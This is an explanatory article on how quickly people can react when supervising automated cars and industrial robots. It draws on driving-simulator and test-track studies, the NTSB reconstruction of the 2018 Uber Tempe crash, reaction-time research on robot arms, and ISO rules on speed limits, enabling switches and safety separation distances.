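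The car in front then swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, when the participant's car was about 3 seconds from it. Participants could also have seen the obstacle briefly on a bend 14 seconds before reaching it. For 76 participants, their own car neither warned them nor braked.

At 70 km/h, a driver braking at 7 m/s² has to start 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Participants who first noticed the obstacle when the other car swerved therefore had about 1.6 seconds to start braking, or slightly longer to steer.

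To prepare these 76 drivers, the researchers had some read a manual stating that they were responsible for supervising the car. The others had half an hour of classroom training, usually some days earlier, which covered objects the car would not detect and included videos of such situations. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained group also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

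| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Attention | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Attention | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Attention | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Attention and hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Attention and hands on wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with about 15 drivers in each group, only a very large difference would have reached significance. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on-wheel groups had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

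Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In interviews, 11 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, but a crash would be more likely to lower a driver's rating than to raise it, so the difference is convincing.

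Some drivers hit the bag even after experiencing an earlier failure. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six of them did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

Trained drivers were still much more likely to hit the obstacle if they looked away from the road. About 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. These percentages imply that six of the nine drivers who glanced away crashed, as did 10 of the 51 (about a fifth) who kept looking ahead.

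The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road. Two researchers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and a rubbish bag or inflatable car on a test track may not seem dangerous. Two of the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. But ordinary owners rarely get classroom training and may have had much longer to become overconfident. Taken at face value, the result would put the situation in ISO 26262's lowest controllability class, C3, because fewer than 90% of the drivers avoided the crash.

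Drivers who distrust the car can respond much earlier. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes accounts from people who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which they had to supervise. Before the car moved, one driver waiting to turn right predicted that it would drive at a woman standing at the crossing. Another saw the display show a passing train as a row of lorries, and braked when the lorries vanished from the screen and the car accelerated. But a third did not see an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out.

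The first two drivers expected a failure or saw a sign of one on the screen, so they could intervene before the danger was obvious. Their accounts do not show how often supervision works, because they come from people who intervened in time.

### How attention declines during a drive

Supervising a reliable car is a vigilance task, which means watching for a long time for something that rarely happens. People tend to get worse at such tasks the longer they continue. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had participants monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

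To measure a decline, researchers have to present hazards throughout the drive. Drivers in everyday traffic may go weeks without encountering one, so they have even less reason to keep looking.

The first experiment by Victor and colleagues shows how far attention can fall when nothing prompts the driver. Thirty participants received only brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Within half an hour, 11 of them had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, and one participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself. Only six drivers steered to avoid the obstacle, and only one did so before the car braked.

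Reminders corrected much of this. Among the 16 drivers who had read the manual and received attention reminders, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds and nobody reported extreme sleepiness. Reminders can therefore keep a driver's eyes on the road, although the crashes show that this does not ensure that the driver will act. (A later section covers what vehicle rules require of driver monitoring.)

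When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and hands-off driving breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than drivers who steered themselves. When the drivers with automatic steering had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they steered less steadily and came closer to a collision. A driver who watches the road throughout may therefore still be less ready to steer than one who has been steering.

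### Two crashes in which the car gave no warning

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2022 crashes involving cars with Level 2 systems. In both, the system gave no warning and the driver acted only in the last second or two.

In the first, the car was leaving a motorway in the evening. It moved onto a curved exit ramp by itself but did not slow down:

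| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 s | The system is active and the car is travelling at 111 km/h |
| 2.4 s | The system stops steering |
| 1.75 s | The system switches off completely and the car leaves its lane |
| 0.75 s | The driver is braking and steering, at 104 km/h |
| 0 s | The car hits the guardrail at 87 km/h |

The driver took over about 1.65 seconds after the system stopped steering, or 1 second after the car left its lane. Neither time would be slow for a driver responding to a clear warning. But the driver took much longer to respond to the first sign of trouble, which was that the car entered a ramp without slowing down. A driver who expected the car to slow for the bend could have noticed the problem then, well before the system stopped steering.

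In the second crash, a car on an urban expressway approached roadworks at night. Cones, signs and a works vehicle with its lights on marked the site, and street lamps lit the road. The system stayed on until the driver took over 1.49 seconds before the collision. The published distances do not fit this timing. They put the car 7 metres from the works vehicle when the driver took over, a distance it would have covered in about 0.3 seconds at its earlier speed. The sequence of events is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

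### Warnings half a second before the car leaves its lane

Li and colleagues then recreated both types of situation on a closed site, using Level 2 cars from two manufacturers. For the first type, the cars drove from a straight road into a right-hand bend at different speeds. The table gives the sideways acceleration each bend requires (speed squared divided by radius) and how long before leaving the lane each car warned its driver.

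| Speed and radius of bend | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, 250 m | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 90 km/h, 500 m | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 110 km/h, 500 m | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed in lane, but came within 8 cm of the line | Stayed in lane |
| 120 km/h, 500 m | 2.2 m/s² | Left lane, 0.48 s warning | Stayed in lane |
| 90 km/h, 250 m | 2.5 m/s² | Left lane, 0.79 s warning | Stayed in lane |
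| 120 km/h, 250 m | 4.4 m/s² | Left lane, 0.42 s warning | Left lane, 0.47 s warning |

The average warning was 0.56 seconds for car A and 0.47 seconds for car B. These averages cover different bends, so they don't show which car warned earlier. Car A's average comes from three bends, while car B left its lane in only one, the most demanding. In that bend, car B warned slightly earlier than car A.

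Half a second is too short for a driver who relies on the warning. In the obstacle tests described below, professional-standard drivers who knew what to expect took between 0.48 and 1.83 seconds to respond to a warning. The lane-keeping function also switched off as soon as the lane warning sounded, so the driver lost steering assistance just when they needed time. A driver who leaves the lane may still be able to steer back if the next lane is empty, but may not be able to avoid a crash if a barrier or another car is alongside.

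For the second type of situation, each car went through eight tests with obstacles that included a stationary car, an overturned car, a pedestrian, a traffic cone and a cardboard box. Car A gave a warning in five tests and car B in two. Neither recognised the overturned car, the cone or the box. At 60 km/h, car B also missed a stationary car, although it stopped when a pedestrian was standing behind a stationary car.

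Tests of two cars cannot show how common late or missing warnings are. The team repeated each test three times, which helps to show whether a particular car behaves consistently but not how other models behave. Neither car had lidar, a laser sensor that could have helped with the obstacles, and software updates can change how a car behaves. The tests still show that a driver cannot assume a Level 2 car will give a usable warning, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove that assumption.

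Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds' notice to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. They calculated both figures rather than measuring them. They started from 1.40 seconds, the average time before impact at which the test drivers took over when a car had missed an obstacle. To this they added 0.47 seconds for steering, which was car B's lane warning, and 2.72 seconds for braking, which was the average takeover time from Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

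The 1.40 seconds mostly reflects the instructions, which required drivers to wait until they were 2 seconds or less from the obstacle before taking over. The steering figure is flawed because a later warning would make drivers appear to need less time. If car B had warned its driver only 0.1 seconds before leaving the lane, the same calculation would give a minimum of 1.50 seconds. Designers should not use either figure as a safe minimum.

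### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a car that would eventually drive itself, but during tests an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. Her task was much like that of a Level 2 driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a video of the operator:

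| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | The lidar detects her. The system classifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path |
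| 1.5 s | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. It can no longer steer round her, and it holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering, which switches off the automation |
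| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the system failed to predict her path. It discarded her previous positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but the system did not alert her until the second had passed. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, which left the operator as the only protection in an emergency.

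The alert came too late to be useful, since nobody can hear a sound, understand it and stop a car in 0.2 seconds. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon to have been responding to it. She had looked up about a second earlier and was probably responding to the sight of Herzberg. Timing her response from the alert would therefore give one of the fastest takeovers ever measured, even though she could no longer have prevented the crash.

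The car was travelling at about 71 km/h. To stop in time at 7 m/s², it had to start braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. It was already too late to stop when the system recognised the danger, and when the operator looked up. If the system had braked fully 1.2 seconds before the expected impact instead of delaying, and the brakes had reached full force immediately, the impact speed could have been roughly 30 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

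The operator's failure came earlier. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her mobile phone during the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An attentive operator who took 1.5 seconds to start braking would have had to recognise the danger about 3 seconds before impact. At that point the system was still switching its classification between "vehicle" and "unknown object" and giving the operator no sign of a problem.

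The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The car's safety depended on the operator never looking away, yet Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and had no adequate way to counter the complacency that comes from watching a system that usually works.

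## How quickly a person can stop a robot by hand

A technician programming an industrial robot has to stand close enough to see exactly where its tool is going. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes this work at a factory where robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets. The technician used a teach pendant, a hand-held control box, to move the arm from weld to weld and store each position. While correcting a position, the technician stood about 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle.

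During this work the arm usually moved at 0.7 cm/s, so it would have needed more than half a minute to cover 25 cm. Between welds, the same robots moved at 23 to 38 cm/s, and at 38 cm/s they covered 25 cm in about 0.7 seconds. The technician had plenty of time at the teaching speed but would have had very little if a fault or a wrong button made the arm move at full speed. The factory recorded no accidents but had one close call, when a power disruption during programming made the arm drop suddenly. Technicians also cleaned the welding tip about 30 times a day, from a spot where they could not reach the emergency stop button.

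According to *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), 27 of 36 people injured by robots in Sweden had been adjusting, repairing or programming them. In a separate set of 170 cases, 145 involved a robot that started unexpectedly, a machine that nobody had stopped, or uncontrolled movement.

### Perceiving, deciding and moving

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the technician's response into three parts:

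> reaction time = perception time + decision time + movement time

Perception time covers seeing that the arm is moving and recognising that the movement may be dangerous. It depends on how easy the movement is to see, which in turn depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and what else the technician is doing. Helander and colleagues propose this curve:

> perception time = shortest time + extra time × e^−(visibility − threshold)

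As an illustration, they suggest a shortest time of 0.05 seconds and a total of 0.3 seconds for a movement that is only just visible. Below the threshold, for example when the technician's back is turned, the technician does not see the movement, so the equation gives no time.

Movement time is the time the hand takes to reach the stop button. Helander and colleagues use a version of Fitts' law, a well-established rule that people take longer to reach targets that are smaller or further away:

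> movement time = k × log₂(distance to button ÷ width of button + 0.5)

The constant k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If k is 0.1 seconds, a hand 15 cm from a button 2.5 cm wide needs about 0.27 seconds to reach it.

The technician has to finish all three parts before the arm arrives. The time available is the distance between the arm and the technician divided by the arm's speed, so an arm 30 cm away and moving at 15 cm/s makes contact after 2 seconds. The paper mistakenly prints speed divided by distance, which would mean that a faster arm leaves more time to escape. Helander and Karwan's longer report has the same error in its main derivation but uses the correct ratio later.

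The model leaves out the time the robot takes to stop. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) adds two terms for this, one for the robot's controller and one for its brakes. A controller delay of 0.1 seconds lets an arm moving at 25 cm/s travel another 2.5 cm before it begins to slow down.

### Deciding whether a movement is dangerous

A technician who sees the arm move in time to react can still be hurt if they mistake the movement for a normal one. Helander and colleagues therefore count both late responses and wrong decisions not to respond as failures.

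Normal and dangerous movements are often hard to tell apart. A robot that is standing still may have finished its work, broken down, or paused until a signal from its program restarts it. Even an experienced technician can find it difficult to tell which.

For the second kind of failure, Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from background noise. The dangerous movement is the signal and ordinary movement is the noise. The technician can correctly stop a dangerous movement, correctly let a safe one continue, miss a danger, or stop the robot needlessly.

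An ideal technician would press the button whenever the movement looked at least β times as likely to be dangerous as safe, where:

> β = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed danger)

Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Then β is about 0.1, and the technician should press the button even when what they see is ten times as likely to occur in a safe movement as in a dangerous one. If a manager complains about every stoppage, the technician may come to treat a missed danger as only 100 times as bad as a needless stop. β then rises to about 10, and the technician waits until what they see is ten times as likely to occur in a dangerous movement as in a safe one.

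How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of movement look. If their appearances follow two bell curves of equal width with peaks two standard deviations apart, the first technician misses about 2% of dangerous movements and the second misses 56%. But the first technician also stops 56% of safe movements, which would make programming almost impossible. Better lighting and training can reduce both kinds of error because they make dangerous movements easier to recognise.

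Helander and colleagues cite studies in which observers adjusted their thresholds too little, keeping them closer to 1 than the ideal. A technician who should press at 0.1 might wait until 0.55, and so miss more dangers than they would at the ideal threshold.

This part of the model predicts whether a technician will press the button, not how long the decision takes, which Helander and Karwan treat as a constant that differs from person to person. They intended the whole model as a framework for experiments, and most of its coefficients still had to be measured.

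### Why a faster arm travels further even though people notice it sooner

Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth between a starting point and a target. In each run of 20 to 30 movements, the arm went past the target three times, and the men had to hit an emergency button as soon as they noticed.

| Arm speed | Approximate reaction time | Mean overrun distance |
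|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, which Helander and colleagues attributed to faster movement being easier to perceive. But the arm's speed tripled between the first and last rows, while the reaction time fell by only about 40%. To keep the overrun at 6 cm, the men would have had to react to the fastest arm in 0.13 seconds.

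Helander and colleagues found that overrun increased in a straight line with speed. The line through the slowest and fastest results is:

> overrun ≈ 3.55 cm + 0.163 s × speed

One plausible explanation is that the men had to see the arm go about 3.5 cm past the target before they could be sure it was not stopping. The slowest arm took 0.24 seconds to cover that distance and the fastest took 0.08 seconds. The men then needed about 0.16 seconds more at every speed, and a faster arm went further in that time. If this is right, slowing the arm has limited benefits, because even a very slow arm would overrun by a few centimetres before anyone reacted.

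These times are close to the best anyone could achieve, because the men had already practised on two overruns, had nothing to do except watch, and faced a fault in at least one movement in ten. A technician at work may be concentrating on a weld and may not have seen a fault for months.

### How far an arm moves before someone stops it

A Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984), which both 1987 papers describe, surprised participants more. They pressed a button on a teach pendant to raise the robot arm, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. Helander and Karwan report that the participants were seven male students, three women and one older person, and that they had to release the button to stop the arm. According to the shorter paper, they pushed a stop button.

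They took 0.53 seconds on average. Adding two standard deviations to allow for slower people gives 1.42 seconds. In that time an arm travels about 20 cm at 14 cm/s and 35.5 cm at 25 cm/s. A technician may have their face 20 to 30 cm from the tool to see it clearly, so the slower arm would stop just short of the face and the faster one would hit it.

The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 cm/s on this basis. A draft standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, set a limit of 6 inches (15 cm) per second, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. The American robot standard of 1986 allowed 25 cm/s, as did a proposal from ISO.

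Adding two standard deviations would cover about 98% of responses on an ordinary bell curve, but with these figures such a curve would put 12% of responses before the arm had moved. The lognormal curve used earlier for takeover times gives these estimates instead:

| Arm speed | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s | Responses too late, face 20 cm away | Responses too late, face 30 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
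| 14 cm/s | 7 cm | 20 cm | 4% | 1% |
| 15 cm/s | 8 cm | 22 cm | 5% | 2% |
| 25 cm/s | 13 cm | 35.5 cm | 18% | 7% |

The percentages exclude the robot's stopping time, and they are rough because 11 participants are too few to show how slow the slowest technicians are. Still, the difference between the limits is clear. At 25 cm/s, an average participant would have stopped the arm with several centimetres to spare, but a substantial minority would not.

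This may explain why experts disagreed about the 25 cm/s limit. Etherton's systems paper describes it as slow enough for people to recognise a hazard and react. Helander and colleagues, with Etherton as a co-author, call it "clearly arbitrary", and Helander and Karwan add that members of the committees that set it had acknowledged this. The limit works reasonably well for a person with average reactions, but they knew of no experiment showing that it was safe for slower people.

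Under the Japanese guidance, the robot had to switch to 14 cm/s automatically when a technician began programming it, but the technician could then raise the speed to as much as 50 cm/s. At that speed, an arm travels 71 cm in 1.42 seconds.

### Distraction, poor light and standing too close

The overrun distance measures people's performance only when they respond. If a technician misses the movement, the arm continues until something else stops it and may crush the technician against a wall or a machine. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* therefore recorded both the overrun and how often people failed to respond. Nine men aged 20 to 30 watched a General Electric P-50 robot at several slow speeds and had to press a button when it moved unexpectedly. None worked as a robot programmer or maintenance technician.

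In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot*, Beauchamp (1989) came closer to real working conditions by giving participants another task while they monitored the robot. The main experiment tested five students and four industrial workers. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when it moved faster, when their other task was more demanding, and when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision.

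Overruns were longer in very dim light (10 lux), but brightening the room beyond 100 lux did not shorten them further. Dim light also seemed to increase the effect of speed, as did low contrast between the arm and its background.

Beauchamp used these results to predict overrun distances and recommended a maximum speed of 17 cm/s for work near robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the person lets go. The recommendation assumes that people keep their faces at least 20 to 30 cm from the robot. With the reaction times from Sugimoto's experiment, an arm moving at 17 cm/s would travel 24 cm in 1.42 seconds, and about 7% of responses would be too late for a face 20 cm away.

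People may not keep that distance, especially from a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked students to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s and 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm/s. An arm would cover these distances in 0.42 and 0.09 seconds, and nobody can react in 0.09 seconds.

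In another of Nagamachi's experiments, students judged it completely safe to pick up a dropped part from under the arm if the robot paused for three or four seconds. Nagamachi considered this a misjudgement, because the robot was still switched on. Helander and Karwan warn that students in a university laboratory may take risks that a working technician would not. Even so, the first result seriously weakens any argument that a low speed limit is enough, since the calculation behind the 14 cm/s limit fails if the technician moves closer because the arm is slow.

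### Where to put the emergency stop button

In the late 1980s, manufacturers put emergency stop buttons on the front, sides or top of the teach pendant, and no standard specified which position was best. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) compared ten positions and two button sizes. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held three fingers on a touch pad while a robot repeated a task. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers and hit the stop button.

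The average times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a small one on the left side. Collins measured only reaching, because the timer started when the men lifted their fingers, after they had seen the fault and decided to act. These times are therefore not directly comparable with Sugimoto's 0.53 seconds, which covers the whole response.

Buttons on the front were the fastest to press, probably because the hand could move straight to them. Where a button was on a surface made no significant difference. Buttons 1 inch (2.5 cm) across were quicker to press than half-inch buttons in every position, but only by about 0.01 seconds on average.

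Fitts' law predicts a bigger benefit from larger buttons than Collins found. Halving the width of the button in the earlier example would add about 0.09 seconds to the movement time. One possible reason for the difference is that Collins's buttons stood 1.6 cm above the pendant, so a man could hit one with any part of his fingers and did not need to aim at its centre.

The best and worst buttons differed by 0.059 seconds, during which an arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 1.5 cm. That distance could matter if someone's hand is beside the tool, but the time difference is small compared with how much people vary in how quickly they notice a problem and decide to act. Collins's advice to put a large button on the same surface as the other keys is sensible and costs little. But at the welding factory, a technician cleaning the tip could not reach the stop button, so changing its size or shape would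 not have helped.

### Switches that respond to letting go or clenching

An enabling device is a switch that the technician has to hold throughout the work. The robot can move only while the switch is held, so the technician can stop it by letting go instead of reaching for a button. To start the robot, the technician must also use separate controls.

A simple enabling switch has two positions, on while the technician squeezes it and off when they let go. This stops the robot if a startled technician drops the pendant. But some people clench their hands when startled, which would keep the robot running. Tests have shown both reactions, according to a note in the American robot standard quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*.

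Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, explain how a third position deals with this:

| Grip | Switch position | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 | cannot move |
| Light squeeze | 2 | can move |
| Hard squeeze | 3 | cannot move |

After a hard squeeze, the technician's grip usually relaxes, and the switch passes back through the middle position. An international standard for electrical equipment requires the switch to stay off during this return, so that the robot does not start again before the technician has checked that it is safe. To turn the switch back on, the technician has to let go fully and squeeze again.

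The switch also has to be comfortable, because a technician may hold it for hours. A 2006 standard limits the force needed for the middle position to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of 1 kg. The third position must take at least twice as much force as the middle one, so that a technician absorbed in the work doesn't stop the robot by accident. If several people are inside the robot's enclosure with their own switches, the robot may move only while all of them hold their switches in the middle position.

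Fukui and colleagues work for IDEC, which makes these switches. They do not report how often people clench instead of letting go, but the case for the third position does not depend on the exact share, because a two-position switch does not stop the robot when someone clenches it.

It is less certain how much time an enabling device saves. It removes the reach, which took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds in Collins's experiment, and a startled technician may stop the arm before consciously deciding to. But participants in Sugimoto's experiment also only had to let go of a button, if Helander and Karwan's account is right, and they still took 0.53 seconds on average. Most of that delay must have come from noticing the wrong movement and deciding what to do. A technician who is looking the other way will keep holding the switch in the middle position, and only an automatic protective stop could then halt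 the arm in time.

Current robots still use the three-position design. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes a button that lets the program run in manual mode when squeezed lightly and stops the arm when released or squeezed hard. The button does nothing in automatic mode, so a person near the robot cannot rely on it then.

### The speed limit today

The 25 cm/s limit is still in force. ISO published a new edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the second part requires every robot installation to have a reduced-speed function of no more than 25 cm/s. It requires an enabling function only under certain conditions. In September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the safety requirements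 they cover under EU machinery law.

The new edition relies less on the robot's ordinary controls to keep it within the speed limit. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists about the draft, explains that a safety function must monitor the speed of Class II robots during manual work at reduced speed. Class II includes all industrial robots except those too weak to pose a significant hazard. Such monitoring addresses the danger at the welding factory, where an arm programmed to move slowly could suddenly move much faster.

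ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, includes a required method for measuring how long a robot takes to stop and how far it moves while stopping. An engineer can add that distance to the distance the arm covers while the technician reacts. The technician's reaction time is harder to obtain. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard also has a manual high-speed mode.

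A low speed gives a person more time to react, and Fukui and colleagues note that it also reduces the robot's kinetic energy, which increases with the square of the speed. An arm at 25 cm/s has about three times the energy of the same arm at 14 cm/s and a quarter of its energy at 50 cm/s. Lower energy makes a blow less severe, but it does little for someone trapped against a wall, because the motors can keep pushing.

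### Collaborative, mobile and humanoid robots

Many newer robots share space with people all day, not only while someone programs them. AIHA's *NIOSH Proposes Study to Improve Safety of Human-Robot Interaction* reports that NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, believes protective barriers no longer suit collaborative and mobile robots. NIOSH funded or carried out much of the 1980s research, but it has recently studied different questions.

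In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (2025), Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people work beside a robot arm in virtual reality. People reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but speed had less effect on their behaviour and performance. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) examined how a mobile robot's speed, path and height affected people's sense of safety, their workload, their trust and the distance they kept. This research can help designers make robots less alarming, but a frightened person may still be slow to stop a robot, and someone who feels safe may be even slower.

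*Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes* (Hattori, Yamada and colleagues, 2014) does measure reaction time, but for dodging a robot rather than stopping it. A robot's sharp tip moved suddenly towards people's eyes. How soon they moved away depended on how close the tip was at the start, but not on the work they were doing. The lack of effect from work seems to conflict with Beauchamp's finding that a demanding task lengthened the overrun. A sharp object coming straight at the eyes may attract attention whatever a person is doing, in a way that an arm drifting past its target does not.

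It is hard to find comparable measurements of how quickly people stop current collaborative, mobile or humanoid robots by hand, and none of these newer studies replaces the 1980s data. That data is also difficult to apply to current robots. Beauchamp, Sugimoto and the others tested people who stood near an arm on a fixed base, usually with a stop control within reach. A worker who meets a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle may not be able to reach a control, and cutting the power to a two-legged robot could make it fall on someone.

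ISO's standard *Robotics* also excludes robots in places open to the public and the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform. The 25 cm/s limit therefore does not automatically apply to a humanoid robot in a shop or a home, where the person who needs to stop it may never have used a teach pendant.

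## Protecting people without waiting for them to react

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a robot's enclosure. When an arm or a body breaks a beam, the robot stops without anyone having to notice the danger or press a button. The curtain has to be far enough from the robot that the robot has time to stop before the person reaches it.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), usually called ISO 13855, explains how to calculate that distance. ISO calls it the separation distance and measures it from where the sensor triggers to the nearest point of the hazard zone. This third edition of the standard replaced the 2010 version in November 2024.

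### How far away the sensor has to be

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a company that sells safety equipment, gives the current formula:

> S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. It combines the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T on a new machine has to use the highest of ten measurements.

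DDS, the reaching distance, is how far a hand or another body part can get before the sensor triggers. According to the trade magazine Controls Drives Automation, it now depends on how far someone can reach over, through and under the detection zone. Z covers anything else that could make the distance too short, such as measurement errors or brakes that weaken over time.

Suppose a light curtain and its controls respond in 0.05 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.22 seconds, and the engineer adds a tolerance of 0.03 seconds. T is then 0.30 seconds. If the reaching distance is 100 mm and the supplement 50 mm, the calculation for a reaching arm is:

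> 2,000 × 0.30 + 100 + 50 = 750 mm

When the result is more than 500 mm, the engineer may repeat the calculation with the walking speed, presumably because nobody can reach that far without also moving their body:

> 1,600 × 0.30 + 100 + 50 = 630 mm

The curtain must be at least 630 mm from the hazard zone. The second result can't reduce the distance below 500 mm. If T were 0.20 seconds, the two results would be 550 and 470 mm, so the engineer would have to use 500 mm.

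The formula has no term for the time a person takes to decide to stop the robot. If a colleague, instead of a curtain, had to see someone walking in and press a stop button, the average response time of 0.53 seconds from Sugimoto's experiment would add 848 mm to the distance, bringing it to about 1.5 metres. With the slow response of 1.42 seconds, it would be 2.9 metres. No distance would be enough if the colleague was looking the other way.

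A correctly placed light curtain stops the robot when someone enters, but a person who walks all the way through may no longer be blocking any beams. Someone outside could then restart the robot while that person is still in danger. Where this is possible, ISO requires extra protection against a restart. The restart control must also be out of reach from inside the guarded area, unless other sensors detect people there.

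### When the robot moves as well

A light curtain guards a fixed area, but when people and robots share the same floor, the distance between them keeps changing. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track that distance, and the robot slows down or stops before the two get too close.

The detailed rules for this first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, which covers complete robot installations. These include the rules for speed and separation monitoring, guiding a robot by hand, and power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The method for calculating the separation distance is now in a mandatory annex, while the contact limits are in an informative one. The first part of ISO 10218, which covers the robots themselves, took over the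 requirements for robots intended for such uses, according to The Robot Report.

Whether people can safely work next to a robot depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade. For this reason, ISO 10218-2 does not use the term "collaborative robot".

*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms of the calculation. The table applies them to a robot moving towards a person at 1 m/s, with 0.1 seconds for the sensors and controls to respond and 0.4 seconds of steady braking. The values in the last two rows are assumed.

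| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.4) s | 800 mm |
| Robot movement before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 100 mm |
| Braking distance | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.4 s | 200 mm |
| Intrusion distance (how far a body part can get undetected) | assumed | 100 mm |
| Uncertainty in the positions of the person and robot | assumed | 50 mm |
| **Separation distance** | | **1,250 mm** |

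Human movement makes up almost two thirds of the distance, but both times in that row are the machine's. The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking straight towards the robot and never reacts. Most people would stop or step back, which gives them an extra margin.

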